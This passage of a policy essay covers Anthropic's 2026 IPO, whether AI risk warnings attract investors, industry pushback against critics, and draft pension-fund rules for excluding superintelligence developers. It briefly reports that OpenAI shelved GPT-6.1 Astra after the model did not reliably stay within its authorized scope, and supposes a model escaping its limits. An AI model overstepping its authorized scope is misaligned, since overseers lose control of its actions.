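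After Anthropic's first day of meetings with investors, orders came to about twice the number of shares on offer, and by the third day they were six times that number, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s $64bn IPO six times oversubscribed*. By 16 November they were nearly seven times the supply, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*. The final orders totaled almost $500 billion for $81 billion of stock. The multiple fell to about six partly because Anthropic had enlarged the offering from a planned maximum of $64.4 billion.

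The nearly $500 billion in orders for Anthropic's shares overstates how much investors were ready to spend. *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that such orders are nonbinding and that investors pad them. An investor who wants $100 million of shares and expects to receive a sixth of the order has reason to request $600 million. UA.News adds that orders totaling a single-digit multiple of the shares on offer are considered moderate for many eagerly awaited listings, although bankers considered this multiple impressive for such a large sale.

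The final outcome is better evidence because investors had to pay. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The offering raised $81.3 billion, passing the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The closing price was 17% above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

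The warnings evidently did not frighten off enough investors to spoil the sale, but Anthropic's revenue is enough to explain the demand without supposing that fear of extinction attracted buyers. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times as much as a year earlier, and more in the third quarter than in the first half. UA.News reports that banks based their valuations on forecast 2028 revenue of $270 billion to $280 billion. Investors were asking whether Anthropic could stay ahead of Google and sell Claude to office workers who don't write software. Morningstar's analyst, who thought the shares were worth $92, likewise discussed growth, costs and competition. Investors may not reveal all their motives, however.

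### What would show cause and effect

The dates can't show whether the warnings attracted money, because a better model leads to both warnings and investment. A developer whose model can break into computers has more reason to warn people and more to sell. Investment can also lead to warnings, since a developer that has just raised billions can afford the computing power to train a more dangerous model.

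OpenAI's experience also contradicts the claim that warnings attract money. It declared Astra "Critical", paused training and shelved a model, and by December it was seeking less money at a lower valuation than in September. If warnings explain Anthropic's success, it is unclear why they did so little for OpenAI. However, the general fall in technology shares that autumn could explain OpenAI's trouble, and revenue could explain Anthropic's success.

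An event study would be more informative. Researchers would collect warnings that investors did not expect and calculate, for each one, how far the developer's share price moved beyond what the rest of the market would predict. If the share normally returns α + β·m on a day when the market returns m, and it actually returns r, the unexplained part is

r − (α + β·m)

Averaging the unexplained part of the share-price change over many warnings would estimate their effect. If that part has a standard deviation of 4% a day, researchers need about 125 warnings for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 1%. They should also leave out any warning that came with a new model. The effect of a researcher's unexpected resignation is easier to isolate, because investors learn little from it about the next product. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November, so researchers would have to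 study earlier warnings through companies such as Alphabet, whose share price depends on many other things.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields moved around AI model releases. Long-term American yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. This method could detect a change in investors' expectations, but studying releases doesn't show what effect a warning has on its own.

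A survey experiment could measure the effects of warnings and shame separately. Researchers could randomly divide several hundred fund managers into three groups and give them all the same description of a developer's technology and finances. The second group would also read a warning that the technology might escape human control, and the third would read that warning and a claim that building the technology is disgraceful. Each manager would then say how much to invest. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the warning, and the difference between the last two would measure the effect of the shame. Managers risk nothing when they invest hypothetical money, so the experiment would be more convincing if some of their choices were carried out with real money.

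In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the related complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants about investing.

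### Signs that warnings cost the companies something

Public concern about AI has grown, which would be surprising if warnings were simply good advertising. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. The National also reports growing public concern in 2026. However, these are opinions of the technology rather than the companies that make it, and ChatGPT still gained users in 2026.

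State legislators have acted on some of the warnings. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A company that takes in $33.2 billion in nine months can easily afford to comply, so these laws don't cancel out whatever benefit the warnings bring. But legislators can build on these laws.

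Opposition to data centres costs the industry more. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. But residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise, so warnings about superintelligence probably explain little of the opposition.

The delayed models are the hardest to explain as publicity. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that month that his company had delayed a model over safety and security. A company can frighten people with a blog post at little expense, but it loses sales when it holds back a finished product. These decisions followed the companies' own tests and several embarrassing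 incidents, so they show that danger can get in the way of making money, but not that campaigners' warnings had an effect.

### Calling AI dangerous and calling it shameful

Nuclear weapons show how a warning can encourage the thing it warns about. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The letter helped start the American bomb programme. The bomb later became a source of prestige too. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), Scott Sagan argues that France wanted the bomb partly as a symbol of great-power status. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

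No country gained prestige from landmines, which almost any army could afford. When campaigners described children losing their legs in fields, they made the manufacturers look worse without making them look impressive. The message also gave people no reason to want their country to lead the world in landmines.

Superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons much more than landmines, so telling people only that it is powerful and dangerous can make its developers seem important. A campaign to stigmatize them also has to say that building it is wrong, even for someone who thinks others will build it anyway. One reader of the OpenAI emails borrowed a line from the New Testament to argue that people should accept that AI will come but shouldn't be the ones to hasten it. Anyone who accepted that principle would have turned down Altman's 2015 proposal, however much they feared Google.

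On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, about 80 researchers, executives and academics tried to shame the company by calling it reckless in what became known as the "misanthropic statement". The signatories included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner. Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range the same day. Most of the orders were already in, so the episode is weak evidence about what a longer campaign could do.

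The signatories were also worried about AI's growing ability to build new versions of itself, which an investor could take as a sign that the product is valuable. Campaigners can hardly avoid mentioning what the technology might do, but they can put more emphasis on the developers' inability to control it, because a system that ignores its operator's limits is harder to sell, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

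## How targeted industries fight back

Companies that campaigners try to shame usually respond. Their responses, together called counter-mobilization, include lobbying, campaign spending, litigation and casting doubt on evidence. Some address the accusation, while others make it harder to accuse the industry.

### Tobacco's research council

In December 1953 the heads of the big American tobacco companies met the public relations executive John W. Hill in New York. Scientists had just reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. Hill convinced the companies that it was better to fund science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it they called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every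 other consideration in our business", said they believed their products were not injurious, and announced a research committee.

Tobacco companies fought back by promoting doubt that smoking caused cancer. A 1969 Brown & Williamson document included the line "Doubt is our product." The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, paid scientists for more than four decades. Much of their work was respectable, which made the strategy hard to attack. The companies could cite a sound study of heredity and cancer, for example, to argue that the causes of cancer were still uncertain. They also publicized the views of scientists who doubted that smoking was to blame.

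When the US government sued, the companies argued that they had made the promises in the Frank Statement sincerely and had kept them. Judge Kessler rejected this in 2006 and found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that she cleared only Liggett, the smallest defendant. Liggett had broken with the others in the 1990s and admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer.

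The penalty was lenient for a fraud that had lasted half a century. Kessler ordered the corrective advertisements and banned terms such as "light" and "low tar". The government had asked for $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, then reduced its total demand to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She awarded none of it, because an appeals court had ruled that the law only allowed measures to prevent future fraud.

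Manufactured doubt gave smokers a reason to wait for more research, and the companies kept selling cigarettes throughout the 52 years between the Frank Statement and the ruling. It did not prevent the Surgeon General's warning in 1964 or the long fall in smoking that followed. The strategy later damaged the companies' reputations, because the documents describing it became some of the best evidence against them.

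### Honest disagreement about AI risk

*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting "knowable facts" to promote an agenda. The harm from smoking was knowable in the 1950s because doctors could count lung cancers among smokers and non-smokers. No comparable count exists for superintelligence, and AI scientists disagree about whether it will harm anyone. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many others thought it much less likely.

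A scientist's honesty about AI risk can't be reliably judged by who employs them. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics of extinction risk, worked for Meta for over a decade, then left to run a start-up based on a rival approach to AI. He still has a financial interest, though a different one. Researchers who warn about extinction may also work for organizations whose donors expect warnings. These interests are a reason to check what someone says, but they don't show that the person is lying.

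It helps to compare what an industry's executives say in public with what they say in private. Tobacco executives' private statements contradicted their public ones. It also helps to ask whether a study's funder could choose its conclusions or block its publication. Lawyers for the Council for Tobacco Research selected some projects because they expected the results to help in court.

Disputing a forecast is also different from hiding or distorting evidence. A developer that calls a forecast of extinction exaggerated may be sincere. If the same developer hid a test in which its model had escaped its limits, or paid experts to obscure the result, it would be misrepresenting a fact it knew. Campaigners who accuse every sceptic of using the tobacco industry's tactics will have trouble being believed if they find a company that really does.

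### Texas boycotts the boycotters

A government that depends on an industry can punish investors who shun it. In 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 13, which restricts state bodies from investing in or contracting with financial firms that "boycott" fossil fuel companies. A companion law, Senate Bill 19, similarly protects the gun industry. Lawmakers summarized the idea as "boycott Texas, and we'll boycott you", according to *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023). The state keeps its own public exclusion list of more than 300 companies.

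Texas towns and school districts borrow by selling bonds, usually through banks that buy the bonds and resell them to investors. Five of the largest of these underwriters, including Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, left the Texas market when the laws took effect. Garrett and Ivanov found that borrowers that had raised most of their money through these five banks paid up to 41 basis points more in interest than borrowers that had not relied on them, or about $410,000 a year on a $100 million bond. They estimated that Texas borrowers would pay an extra $300 million to $500 million in interest on the $31.8 billion they borrowed in the first eight months under the laws.

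Bond Case Briefs' *Texas and Oklahoma Anti-ESG Laws Defended Amid Attacks* (2024) reports that the state's comptroller, Glenn Hegar, called such studies "erroneous and fundamentally flawed". He argued that many other things affect borrowing costs, including the general rise in interest rates. But rates rose for everyone, and the researchers also compared Texan borrowers with similar ones in other states. A better objection is that their estimate combines the two laws. Four of the five banks seem to have been targeted mainly for their gun policies, so the cost of protecting oil companies alone may have been much smaller.

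The law changed what some investors were willing to do in public. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left two climate alliances, and in June 2025 Texas took it off the list. Grogan-Fenn (2026), in *Texas SB 13 Struck Down*, reports that Texan state funds had withdrawn billions of dollars from listed firms. It is much less clear that the law lowered any oil company's borrowing costs.

In February 2026 a federal judge, Alan Albright, struck down the Texas law. He ruled that it violated free speech and defined a boycott too vaguely for firms to know what was prohibited, according to Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock*. On 29 May an appeals court let Texas enforce the law again while the court considered the case. One of its judges, James Ho, wrote in the Fifth Circuit's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026) that the law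 "is about spending, not speech" and that officials may "boycott those who boycott others". But at a hearing on 5 November, the judges told Texas there "seems to be an arbitrariness" in the law, Brewer (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Pushes Texas To Explain ESG Energy Boycott Law*.

Texas penalizes firms that refuse fossil fuel business "without ordinary business purpose". A similar law for AI would create a problem for campaigners even if few investors were listed under it. An investor who avoided AI developers because of uninsurable losses could claim such a purpose, but one who called their work shameful could not. The law would therefore discourage investors from giving the moral explanation needed to spread a stigma, though it might leave them free to stay away quietly.

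### From arms makers to national champions

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, European arms makers feared that the European Union would label weapons a socially harmful investment. Their trade associations argued that defence should count as a sustainable investment because nothing is sustainable without security.

Financial institutions began to agree after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Swedish bank SEB had only recently barred its funds from investing in arms makers, but it allowed some funds to do so from April 2022. In 2024 the European Commission wrote that the defence industry enhances sustainability because it contributes to peace and security. That same year, the trade body for British fund managers said that investing in defence was compatible with their environmental and social standards.

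The arms industry won most of what it wanted, but probably more because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine than because of its argument, which it could have made before the war. Rising share prices also made it more expensive for investors to avoid arms makers. Many of these investors continued to exclude makers of landmines and cluster munitions, where treaties backed the stigma, but Norway's review shows that makers of nuclear weapons may be the next to be readmitted.

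The argument also doesn't show that every arms company's business is ethical. A country may have to buy tanks to survive, but the company that makes them may also sell to a government that bombs civilians.

AI developers make a similar argument about China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese companies could train on any data while American ones could not use copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". The broader argument is that somebody will build superintelligence, and that American restraint would let China do so first, which would be worse. This lets a developer accused of recklessness present itself as defending its country.

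The argument has some force against divestment and boycotts, which mostly affect Western companies. A European pension fund that refuses to invest in Anthropic does nothing to slow a state-backed laboratory in Beijing. The argument is much weaker against an agreement that binds both the United States and China. It also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. If nobody can, as many campaigners believe, it makes little difference which country builds it.

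The China argument has worked better on the president than on Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had said that a patchwork of state laws would help China. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, citing the race with America's adversaries.

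### Leading the Future

The AI industry has spent more on elections than on any other response. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. It wants a single set of light national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million.

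The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted strict rules and reward friendly ones in both parties. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, reports that Leading the Future has one arm for each party and a non-profit arm that can run advertisements without naming its donors. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 campaigns and found an advertisement from the Democratic arm praising a Utah candidate who had "fought back against MAGA", and another AI-funded advertisement calling a Texan Republican a "MAGA warrior".

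The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The company gave $20 million to an affiliated non-profit, according to *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform* (Birnbaum, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic forbids the non-profit to spend this money on elections. The restriction may limit election spending less than it seems to, because the non-profit could use Anthropic's money for other work and put more of its other donations into elections.

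| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won in November | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which takes the Public First total from the group itself. The totals are higher than the $79 million that an independent tracker counted for all AI super PACs, perhaps because the tracker covered only races for Congress. Leading the Future also spent money outside those races, including more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

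Meta set up its own groups and concentrated on the states, which have passed most AI laws. By early 2026 it had committed about $65 million to these groups, including $20 million for one in California. State legislative races are cheap, so the money could have more effect there than in congressional races, and the spending attracts less national attention.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district and lost the Democratic primary in June. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act remains law. The industry defeated Bores without gaining an ally, though it may have been more interested in frightening other legislators, as the campaigner Sacha Haworth alleges in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

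Most of the network's 41 winners in November were running in safe seats, which makes its record less impressive than it looks. Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested races in the general election. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

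The network cannot rely on the winners it backed, either. Byron Donalds, whom it helped in Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation. Voters also elected Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. Still, the industry needs fewer allies than its critics do if it only wants to stop legislation. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election, so a minority can block it.

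### Did the spending feed the stigma?

Spending against critics can make an industry look guilty or frightening, and it gives reporters a reason to write about the critics. Bores said the money spent against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). After the November results, he called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "just kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). He is not a neutral judge, because he lost to a campaign the industry funded.

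The donors' behaviour is better evidence. Brockman dropped his second donation after employees complained, and Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future's super PAC, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. Bot Mutiny also reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Donors may hide for many reasons, but people who are proud of a cause usually support it openly. Even Sam Altman, who had said in June that "we have to be able to fight back", said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

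The clearest sign of courtesy stigma (stigma by association) among candidates is that Graham's opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". But Lasher, who had not asked for Leading the Future's help, did not visibly suffer from the millions it spent against his rival. An industry may be able to attack its critics without tainting the candidate who benefits.

It is hard to infer the effect of AI money from the election results, because Democrats won across the country and Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency industry also spent heavily on losing candidates. In exit polls, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills rather than super PACs. Sledge suggests that the groups avoided contested races because the public had turned against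 AI. However, Leading the Future considered money more effective in primaries, where candidates are less well known, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Researchers could test this more fairly by comparing similar candidates who did and did not take the industry's support, and by asking voters what they knew about it. The evidence so far suggests that the spending embarrassed some of the donors, but there is much weaker evidence that it made any candidate lose an election.

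### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to become more commercial, and OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Midas Project. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, at his home. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, California's law on catastrophic AI risks, and Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about it.

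OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding the groups. It had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, but messages about a California bill had no obvious connection to the lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

A large company can issue a subpoena at little expense, but a small charity may spend weeks and pay legal fees responding to one. The head of the Midas Project said the subpoena also made his organization difficult to insure. California's governor still signed SB 53 in September 2025. When Calvin described his experience in October, Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The subpoenas gave the company's critics more publicity. If they also led other groups to keep quiet, this would be almost impossible to observe.

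### Supporting a law after weakening it

The industry has had more success with the content of laws than with lawmakers. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they didn't. The governor vetoed it. SB 53, which followed a year later, mostly requires disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it.

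New York's governor reduced the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before signing the bill in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Six months later the super PAC Leading the Future, which OpenAI disowns, spent millions to defeat one of the law's authors.

Supporting a mild law makes a company look responsible while requiring little of it, and may make a stricter law seem less urgent. Such support can still be useful. OpenAI later backed independent audits, which go further than SB 53, after pressure from its employees and others. Campaigners can reasonably accept a company's support, but should check whether it helped weaken the bill before backing it.

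### Keeping companies out of policymaking

Tobacco campaigners eventually stopped treating the companies as one interest group among many. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests" of the industry. Guidelines adopted in 2008 explain how, starting from the premise that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable. The rule binds officials rather than companies, so it does not depend on the companies agreeing to behave better. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

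| What the tobacco guidelines recommend | What an AI equivalent would forbid |
|---|---|
| Meet companies only when regulation requires it, and do so openly | Private meetings with developers about pending AI rules |
| Reject partnerships and voluntary agreements | Accords like the one developers signed at the White House in September 2026 |
| Avoid conflicts of interest among officials | Letting people with shares in a developer write safety standards |
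| Give the industry no special benefits | Tax breaks for data centres that train frontier models |
| Deny the industry credit for its charity | Official praise for developers' grants to safety research |

An American version could not stop Leading the Future from buying advertisements, because the Supreme Court treats independent political spending as protected speech. It could still stop an official from turning a developer's draft into a regulation. It would have to apply equally to Anthropic, even though Anthropic asks for stricter rules, because a developer may favour rules that suit its own products.

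The tobacco premise is also hard to apply to AI. A health ministry can regulate cigarettes without the manufacturers' advice, and no amount of smoking is good for anyone. Governments can't yet test a frontier model properly without the developer's cooperation, and they may want the same company's systems in their hospitals. A workable rule would therefore require developers to hand over models and test results but give them no say in the law. Even this would be hard to enforce while most people who understand frontier models work, or have worked, for the companies that build them.

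## Writing an investor exclusion rule for superintelligence

A pension fund can stop investing in AI developers without a new law, but it needs a rule that defines which companies its managers should avoid. As of December 2026, no fund, church, index provider or campaign seems to have adopted such a rule for superintelligence, or even published a full draft of one. Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no campaign had suggested redirecting investment to prevent dangerous AI. One online commenter has proposed an index that excludes companies developing artificial general intelligence, such as Google and Meta, so that savers could choose a pension that avoids them, but nobody appears to have built it.

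### What investors ask of AI companies now

Existing policies mostly concern how well boards supervise AI. Florida's $257 billion state pension investor may vote against directors who fail to set risk guidelines or bring in expertise, according to Pension Policy International's *US pension funds to target directors over AI oversight failings*. Under its policy, a San Francisco fund generally won't vote against directors over AI. The AI shareholder proposals that came closest to a majority asked Netflix and Apple for more transparency, and received 43.3% and 37.5% of the votes.

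Gillam and Wade of CPP Investments, which manages Canadian pension money, describe solid AI governance as the core expectation of companies that develop or use AI. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre warns that investors' ethical screens are too outdated to detect investments in military AI, partly because many of the start-ups are private.

A company could satisfy all of these policies and still build superintelligence. A board with more AI expertise might help the company build it sooner.

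### Banning the product or judging the conduct

A product-based criterion suits campaigners who think that nobody should build superintelligence, however carefully. The rule has to say "develop", because nobody produces superintelligence yet. Norway's oil fund offers a model for this wording. *Values and Responsibility* (2020), the report of the government committee that reviewed the fund's ethics, proposed that the weapons criterion apply to companies that "develop or produce" banned weapons, and the fund's current guidelines use the same words.

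A conduct-based criterion would let an investor exclude reckless developers without excluding careful ones. Norway's guidelines already have a catch-all for "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms", which the committee kept for problems that no other criterion covers. An investor with a similar clause could use it against an AI developer without writing a new criterion. But the investor would have to show that racing to superintelligence violates a norm people already accept, and then judge safety work that outsiders can barely see. Norges Bank's *Consultation response, NOU 2020:7 Values and Responsibility* (2020) calls for the same strict standard of evidence for every criterion.

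For exclusion, then, the product-based version is easier to apply, provided that the investor can tell who is developing the product.

### Four possible triggers

An investor could start with what companies announce:

> The fund shall not invest in a company that aims to build AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, whatever the company calls it.

The names of Meta's AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the company Safe Superintelligence are public evidence of what they aim to build. Because both could drop the word "superintelligence", the draft rule describes what the system would do. Anthropic already tends to write about "powerful AI" instead, which its chief executive defined in 2024 as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

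Companies could still dispute whether a description of superintelligence covers their aims. Fortune (2025) defines superintelligence as outperforming "the entirety of humanity" at most cognitive tasks, so a company could admit that it wants to build AI that outperforms every individual but deny that it wants to outperform everyone combined. A rule based only on declarations would also encourage companies to stop discussing their aims, because it would punish those that were candid.

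Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is harder to talk away:

> The fund shall not invest in a company that has trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about a month. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed the European threshold in 2023, so the Californian one is a better choice for a rule about superintelligence.

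Developers have to notify the European Commission when a model passes its threshold, and the Commission is supposed to publish a list of such models. For other models, an investor can often estimate the compute as

6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) used for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Zhipu's GLM-4.5, released in 2025, used 32 billion parameters per token and 23 trillion tokens. That comes to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold. A company can therefore stay below either threshold by training more efficiently, or by keeping N and D secret. The threshold could also catch a large model that nobody intends to turn into superintelligence.

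A capability trigger would look at what the model can do:

> The fund shall not invest in a company whose AI matches or exceeds skilled professionals in most kinds of intellectual work, as measured by an independent evaluator.

Investors could base exclusion on test results from government institutes, from non-profits such as METR, and from the companies themselves. But a company could withhold its best model from outside testers, give them a weaker version, or stop publishing its own ratings. A fund that excluded OpenAI for rating GPT-6 Astra "Critical" would encourage other developers to rate their models as less dangerous. Exclusion based on test results might also come too late, because selling a developer's shares wouldn't help much after evaluators had confirmed that its system outperforms everyone at nearly everything.

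The last option is to look for an activity that could lead to superintelligence, such as automating AI research:

> The fund shall not invest in a company that uses its own AI models to carry out a substantial part of the research on their successors.

This rule could take effect well before anyone builds superintelligence. Prospectuses and executives' speeches provide some evidence, and Anthropic describes using AI to build better AI as part of its core plan in its filing. But there is no agreed way to measure how much of a company's research is automated. A developer could describe the work as ordinary coding assistance, which nearly every software company now uses, or move it to a contractor.

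Each trigger is easy to escape alone, so it makes sense to combine them:

> The fund shall not invest in a company that, itself or through entities it controls, develops AI meant to significantly outperform humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, whatever the company calls it. A company counts as developing such AI if
>
> 1. this is its main declared purpose, or
> 2. it has trained either a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or one that ranks alongside such models in independent tests, and it declares this aim or uses its models for a substantial part of the research on their successors.

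A company can still escape the second clause by keeping quiet about both its aims and its research. An investor could reduce this problem by adopting the committee's view that when the risk of a serious violation is high enough, a company's unwillingness to answer questions can help make that risk unacceptable. Norges Bank urged caution because a company may stay silent because of a lawsuit, or because it doesn't understand who is asking. The investor could reasonably ask twice, explain the consequences, and then treat a refusal as evidence.

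### How large a part of the business?

Many exclusion rules apply only when a product brings in a minimum share of a company's revenue. Superintelligence brings in none, so such a rule would exclude no developer.

A minimum share of research spending would cover companies that specialize in superintelligence but could miss very large companies, where even a big program may be a small share of the total. Norway's original coal rule had this problem because it covered only companies that got at least 30% of their income or business from thermal coal. In 2019, the Norwegian government explains, it added absolute limits for companies with large coal operations that fell below 30%. A mining company that extracts more than 20 million tonnes a year can now meet the criterion regardless of its other business.

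An AI rule could likewise cover companies that spend 30% of their research budget or $5 billion a year on frontier models. Alphabet spent about $49 billion on research and development in 2024, so $5 billion would be only about a tenth of that. But companies rarely report spending on frontier models separately. The compute threshold already exempts most small developers, so the draft doesn't need a spending test.

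There is also a moral argument against minimum shares. In January 2026 several Norwegian Christian groups, including the Church of Norway's ecumenical council, wrote to the commission reviewing the oil fund's ethics. Their letter, Kvekerhjelp and KFUK-KFUM's *Innspill til utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond* (2026), argues that a violation is no less serious because the company is big enough to do many other things.

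### Part-owners and suppliers

The Norwegian wording, "itself or through entities it controls", would cover Alphabet's ownership of Google DeepMind but not Microsoft's stake in OpenAI or Amazon's in Anthropic. A fund could add that owning 20% or more of an excluded developer counts as developing the technology, since accountants usually treat a stake of that size as giving its owner significant influence. This clause would cover Microsoft, which owns somewhere between 23% and 27% of OpenAI, but not Amazon or Google through their stakes of about 14% each in Anthropic. Its weakness is that Microsoft's stake could fall below 20% without Microsoft selling any shares, if OpenAI issued enough new ones to others.

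Chips and cloud services are the closest thing AI has to the "key components" of nuclear weapons. Norway has not normally excluded companies for making a product with several uses just because one of those uses is nuclear. The committee suggested that exceptions might become necessary as more products acquired several uses. Norges Bank replied that this could require "demanding distinctions" and wanted to keep the practice unchanged.

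Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud have thousands of uses, so the same approach would exempt them. The rule could still cover a supplier that builds chips or a data centre specifically for an excluded developer. *Decision to exclude companies that*, from the Norwegian pension company KLP, cites a case involving BAE Systems in which maintaining nuclear weapons counted as producing them. By that reasoning, a cloud company that keeps a developer's dedicated training cluster running could count as taking part in the development.

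### Before a listing and after an exclusion

An index fund might have to buy OpenAI shares soon after the company lists, then sell them once the company is excluded. Norges Bank faced this problem with new tobacco companies. It supported allowing product-based exclusions of companies that were in the fund's benchmark index but not yet in its portfolio, to avoid the cost of buying shares only to sell them. An AI rule should let a fund decide whether to exclude a company before its shares start trading, and should also cover private funding rounds and loans.

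A company should become eligible for investment again if it publicly gives up the aim of building superintelligence, trains no larger models for two years and lets an independent auditor check its compliance. Selling the laboratory to its own staff should not be enough if the company keeps financing it, a loophole that Hanwha's sale of its cluster munition business suggests. The exclusion could also end if the October 2025 statement's conditions on scientific agreement and public support were met, and campaigners who accept that statement could hardly object to this.

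### The draft applied to eight companies

The results depend on facts that some of the companies don't disclose.

| Company | Declares the aim? | Trains at this scale? | Automates its own research? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | A stated goal | Excluded before it lists |
| Anthropic | Yes, as "powerful AI" | Very probably | Part of its core plan | Excluded |
| Alphabet | Debatable | Very probably | To some extent | Probably excluded |
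| Meta | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Probably excluded |
| Microsoft | Yes, as "humanist superintelligence" | Unclear | Unclear | Excluded through its OpenAI stake |
| Nvidia | No | Not as far as is known | Unclear | Allowed |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes, its only purpose | Unknown | Unknown | Excluded, though private |
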